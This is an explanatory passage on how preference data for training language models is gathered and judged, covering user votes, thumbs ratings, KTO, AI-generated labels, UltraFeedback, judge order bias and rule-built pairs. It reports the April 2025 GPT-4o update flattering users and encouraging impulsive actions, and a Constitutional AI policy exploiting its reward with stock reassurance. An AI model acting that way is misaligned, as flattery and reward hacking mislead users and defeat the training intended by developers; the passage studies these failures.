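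Unlike labelers, users choosing between two answers have read no instructions, and they want to get back to what they were doing. If the answers are nearly the same, a click may reflect little more than which one the user read first. But the request is real, and the user knows what it was for.

Some developers use these choices only to compare two models, not for training. Before launching a new model, for example, OpenAI tests it with a small number of users and looks at their side-by-side preferences, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and how they use the product, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

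On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. Hiding the names prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and visitors who see no difference can choose a tie instead of picking at random. Ranking the models requires only the result of each vote, but training a reward model also requires the prompt and both answers.

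People choose whether to visit Arena, what to ask and whether to vote. Those who visit a website to compare chatbots are probably more interested in the technology than most users, and may ask questions to test a model rather than because they need the answers. Collecting more votes from the same kind of visitor makes the ranking more precise, but not more representative of other users.

### Why a thumb is not a comparison

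Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This is easier than showing two answers, because the product only has to generate one and the user can ignore the buttons.

Suppose one user gives a thumbs-up to a recipe and another gives a thumbs-down to an answer about tax. A developer can't simply treat the recipe as chosen and the tax answer as rejected. The prompts differ, so their offsets don't cancel in the reward model's loss. The second user may have disliked a correct and clear answer because they owed the tax. The two users may also have different standards for a thumbs-up.

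Thumbs ratings also come only from users who choose to click. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and users are satisfied with 9,000 of them. If they click thumbs-up on 1% of the satisfactory answers and thumbs-down on 10% of the others, the developer receives 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. More than half of the feedback is negative, although users liked 90% of the answers. With different click rates, the same answers could have produced almost entirely positive feedback.

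### Training on single labels

In *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Stanford and the company Contextual AI proposed a loss for labels of this kind. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

Like DPO, KTO trains the policy directly and scores an answer by the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. DPO subtracts the log-ratio of the rejected answer, but a thumb has no rejected answer to go with it. KTO subtracts a reference point z₀ instead:

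$$s = \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} - z_0$$

$$L_{\text{up}} = \lambda_D \big(1 - \sigma(\beta s)\big), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \lambda_U \big(1 - \sigma(-\beta s)\big)$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable answers, respectively. In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it would require slow sampling, so the researchers estimate it. They pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, using zero if the average is negative.

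Suppose β is 0.1, z₀ is 2, both weights are 1 and the log-ratio of an answer is 7. Then s is 5 and σ(βs) is 0.62, so the loss is 0.38 for a thumbs-up and 0.62 for a thumbs-down. Training raises the answer's probability after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down. If the policy raises the probability of popular answers through a crude general change, z₀ tends to rise as well, so the loss barely falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this pushes the policy to learn what makes a particular answer good.

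The weights can compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ_D times the number of desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of undesirable answers. With 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, λ_U could be 1 and λ_D between 1.1 and 1.7. The weights don't address the reason for the imbalance, however. If people click mainly when an answer annoys them, the data will still contain little about the answers they found useful but didn't rate.

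KTO is also less affected than DPO by some mistaken labels. Its update is proportional to σ(βs)(1 − σ(βs)), which is 0.25 when βs is 0 and 0.007 when βs is −5. If someone accidentally clicks thumbs-up on an answer that the policy has learned to avoid, the click has almost no effect. In DPO, a pair whose scaled difference is −5 gets an update of nearly full strength, 0.99. However, KTO also ignores correct labels that are hard to learn, as its developers acknowledge.

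The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same preference data with DPO and with KTO. It solved 40.0% of grade-school mathematics problems after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. With only one answer per prompt, which removed all the pairs and halved the data, KTO still reached 50.0%. The differences were much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the model scored 58.2% after DPO, 58.6% after KTO and 58.0% after KTO with one answer per prompt. In another experiment, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers and adjusted the weights.

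The researchers made most of these labels by splitting existing comparisons, marking the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. None came from users clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The researchers called this way of assigning labels naive, and it marks a good answer as undesirable if it lost to a better one. The experiments show that a policy can learn from single labels, but they don't test what happens when users decide which answers to label.

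### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training an update to GPT-4o, and finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

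A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.50. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.52. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

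User feedback also contributed to the decision to release the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A test based on users' immediate reactions was unlikely to detect a problem that came partly from rewarding those reactions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are feedback of this kind because they record how users feel after reading an answer rather than whether its advice turned out well.

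The explanation remains tentative. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal, so they don't show how much of the flattery the signal caused. They also don't report how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users clicked the buttons, or how those users differed from the rest.

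### A labeler's screen as a prompt

A developer can get comparisons from a language model by putting what a human labeler would see into a prompt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to replace human judgments of which reply was less harmful. Their prompt contained a conversation, a principle for choosing between two replies, the replies, marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers wrote 16 principles, picked one at random for each comparison and put several solved examples before the question.

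The researchers take the probabilities the model gives to (A) and (B) as the next piece of text, without having it write an answer. They rescale these to sum to 1, so 0.42 and 0.18 become 0.7 and 0.3. The rescaled values serve as soft labels for the reward model, which in this example gives a target score difference of 0.85. Soft labels record uncertainty that a person's single click can't. They worked much better than recording only the more probable option, perhaps because the model's probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well.

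The researchers also tried asking a chat model to reason step by step before answering. It identified the better reply more often, but it usually chose a winner while reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 would push the scores 4.6 apart, and policies trained on such labels gave extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best of the settings tried. This caps the target score difference at 0.41 and discards most of the model's stated confidence.

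The final reward model was trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Workers judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness, and the resulting policy almost never evaded sensitive questions.

However, the comparison favored the AI labels. The human labels about harm came from an earlier period, when the instructions asked only for the less harmful reply and workers often rewarded flat refusals. In the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one, so the policy trained on the older labels had learned a different standard from the one in the test. AI labels did have a practical advantage, because the researchers could change the standard by rewriting a few principles, without collecting new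 human labels. The policy trained on AI labels still exploited its reward. After too much training, it added stock reassurance to many replies, including "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### UltraFeedback

A language model can also rate each answer, and a developer can turn the ratings into pairs. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and got four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The rating prompt described what each score meant, asked for a reason with each score, and showed all four answers together so that GPT-4 would apply the same standard to them.

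To get one number per answer, the researchers averaged the four ratings. Suppose the answers to one prompt received these ratings:

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

A developer can use all six pairs or, in the simpler method that Lambert describes, pair the highest-rated answer, A, with a random lower-rated one (B, C or D). Averaging gives the four qualities equal weight. A fluent answer that follows instructions but is false could therefore receive 5, 1, 4 and 5, for an average of 3.75, and be chosen over C.

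Cui and colleagues report 340,025 pairs, about 89% of the 383,802 possible with four answers per prompt. Most of the missing pairs probably had equal averages. The researchers included large and small models from the same families so that a family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers, and a reward model couldn't rely on that style to tell them apart.

A reward model trained only on these ratings predicted people's choices correctly 66.8% of the time on average across four human preference datasets. Adding human comparisons to its training raised this to 71.0%. Most of the gain came on the three datasets whose training data had been added. On the fourth, which the reward model never trained on, accuracy hardly changed (65.1% and 65.2%). Human data may therefore have helped mainly by teaching the reward model the habits of particular groups of labelers.

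### Swapping the order

When a language model compares two answers, its choice can depend on which comes first. Researchers test for this by asking about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. The choice passes the test if the model picks the same answer both times. If the model instead picks the same position both times, its choice depended on the order.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on two standard collections of paired answers: JudgeBench, where the labels reflect correctness, and MT-Bench, which has more open-ended questions.

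| Test | Choices that changed after swapping |
|---|---|
| JudgeBench, 534 pairs | 32% to 50% |
| MT-Bench, 1,802 pairs | 17% to 38% |

Randomness doesn't explain these changes. On 100 pairs, asking again in the same order changed no choices, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. On JudgeBench, the models' first choices were right for 60% to 69% of the pairs that passed the swap test and 47% to 51% of those that failed it, which is about what guessing would achieve.

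Commercial models have the same problem to varying degrees. *BayesJudge* (2026) used three of them to compare summaries. It lists 908 comparisons in which the order affected the choice of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In 87% of these, the model picked the second summary in both orders, and it picked the first in both orders only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference for the second position. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models judged chatbot answers that contained advertising. When the order was swapped, they gave inconsistent results 31.4% of the time on average, and the most stable model did so 24.4% of the time.

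A larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), measured how strongly each of 21 models favored one position on MT-Bench. One position's win rate differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The difference was only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, despite its strong preference in the summary comparisons, so a developer can't assume that a result from one task applies to another.

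This measure can also miss order effects. Suppose a model changes its choice on 40 of 100 pairs when the order is swapped, picking the first position both times in 20 of them and the second position both times in the other 20. Each position wins half the time, so the measured bias is zero, even though the choice depended on order in 40% of the pairs.

Developers can combine the results from both orders into a better label. If the probability of choosing answer A is 0.8 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average gives a soft label of 0.55. With hard labels, they can record a tie when the choice changes with the order, as Bansal and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Showing each pair once in a random order takes half as many comparisons, but it leaves the unreliable labels in the data.

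Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of model calls. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict which choices would change after a swap, using the model's internal activations just before its first answer. Given one pair where the choice changed and one where it didn't, their predictor ranked them correctly 62% to 85% of the time on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. A developer could swap only the high-risk pairs, although they didn't test how many calls this would save. Checking every order of UltraFeedback's prompts would take far more calls, since four answers can appear in 24 orders.

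Order effects can remain even when answers are rated one at a time, because changing the order of the criteria in the scoring instructions can change the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering the criteria changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. In a dataset that uses the highest-rated answer as the chosen one, each new top answer would produce a different training pair.

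### How well language models agree with people

Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs that GPT-4 had also judged, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. Random answers would agree 33% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 could replace a student about as well as another student could.

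GPT-4's mistakes were less evenly spread. On mathematics, coding and logic, it judged the researchers' own trained model more harshly than people did. When an expert worked out which answers were correct, the results closely matched the people's judgments. This is a weakness in judging specialized answers, for which human labelers are most expensive.

Newer models have improved most on this kind of question. Norman and colleagues compared models' choices with expert preferences on MT-Bench and with correctness labels on JudgeBench. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched for five of the 21 models.

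| Model | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6 | 81.2 |

On MT-Bench, all 21 models matched people's preferences between 79% and 85% of the time, and two years of progress made almost no difference. Agreement is probably limited by disagreement among people, since even a more capable model can't agree with both of two experts who prefer different answers. Identifying correct answers has no such limit, and the best models now do it very well.

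The researchers emphasize Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and gives a less favorable result, between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench. The match rates leave out comparisons that people called ties, but kappa apparently includes them. For two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.70. Part of the drop to 0.51 therefore seems to come from the models' difficulty in recognizing ties, as well as from the correction for chance.

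### Separate scores and side-by-side rankings at RedNote

The Chinese social platform RedNote uses both formats to train a model that answers search queries. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how human experts set the standard and language models then apply it on a large scale.

The experts see the user's query, the candidate answers and the source material. They first score each answer separately on requirements such as factual accuracy, safety and format, then rank the answers side by side for overall quality. RedNote can therefore judge the requirements by an absolute standard and qualities such as usefulness by a relative one.

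Language models can also influence the experts who check them. One group of experts therefore sees only the query and the answer, while another also sees the automatic judge's reasoning and citations. The second group can catch subtle factual errors but may trust the reasoning too much. When the two groups disagree, senior experts decide.

Language models calibrated on these judgments then score new answers during training, and simple programs check format and length. The reward is B × U, where U is a weighted average of the quality scores and B combines the scores for the m basic requirements:

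$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

Each score sᵢ is between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.01. If an answer meets every requirement, B is 1. B is meant to prevent a useful or well-written answer from making up for a failed requirement, but it only partly prevents this because the formula averages over the requirements. Wu and colleagues list nine requirements. If an answer scores 0 on one and 1 on the other eight, B is about 0.60, so an answer with an invented fact could still keep about 60% of its reward.

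On 2,800 comparisons by experts, the system ranked the better answer higher 86.5% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a language model trained to reason and then give its own scores. RedNote then tested the trained policy on 10% of its traffic. The share of searches in which people spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and people immediately searched again 2.81% less often. RedNote used this behavior to check the result rather than as the reward. The check is rough, since someone may spend more than five seconds on an answer because it is confusing.

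### Pairs built by rule

For some prompts, a program can pick the better answer. In mathematics, a developer can sample several solutions, compare each final result with the known answer, and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Nobody has to read either solution, and their order does not affect the label.

A program can also check explicit instructions. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer sends a model two versions of the request, one with the rule about the letter and one without it, and stores both poems under the full request:

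| Part of the training example | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a short goldfish poem and start every sentence with g |
| Chosen | The poem written with the rule, which begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" |
| Rejected | The poem written without the rule, which begins "In circles bright" |

A program can check the rule by splitting each poem into sentences and looking at the first letters. All four sentences in the chosen poem start with g, while none of the three in the rejected poem do. The second model call never received the rule, but the developer stores its poem under a prompt that includes it, which makes the poem a bad answer to that prompt. Leaving the rule out of the stored prompt would ruin the example, because nothing would then explain why the first poem should be preferred.

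The developer still needs to run the check on both answers, because a model can fail to follow a rule it was given or happen to follow one it wasn't given. Suppose the rule is to write fewer than 100 words, and 40% of poems written without the rule are that short. Even if every poem written with the rule follows it, both answers will follow it in 40% of the pairs, and the labels on those pairs will be arbitrary.

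A rule also covers only what the program tests. A text that repeats "Goldfish." four times obeys the instruction about the letter g, and a solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out. A program can also reject a correct answer, such as "1/2" when it expects "0.5". Developers can reduce these problems by having a person or a language model judge the qualities that the rule leaves out, but the comparison then also depends on that judgment.

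The two answers may also differ in ways unrelated to the constraint. Lambert notes that the goldfish poem written without the constraint was worse overall, so a reward model could predict this label from the poem's quality without checking any letters. If most pairs differ in this way, the reward model may never learn to check the constraint. A developer could counter this by including pairs in which the answer that breaks the constraint is otherwise better.

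### What developers disclose about the mix

According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much of the preference data behind the latest leading models comes from people and how much from AI. He also reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections of human preferences.

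Professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, though Lambert expects AI feedback to take over a larger share of the work. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model, because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract at about $500,000.

Even if companies published counts of comparisons, these would only partly show how much people, language models and automatic checks each influence the reward. In the Constitutional AI experiment, a language model supplied 57% of the comparisons, but these all concerned harm, while people supplied every judgment of helpfulness. A developer can also give a small dataset a large weight in the reward. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists some of the signals it considers when it designs rewards, including whether answers are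 correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. It doesn't disclose the weight of each signal or whether a person, a model or a program supplies it.
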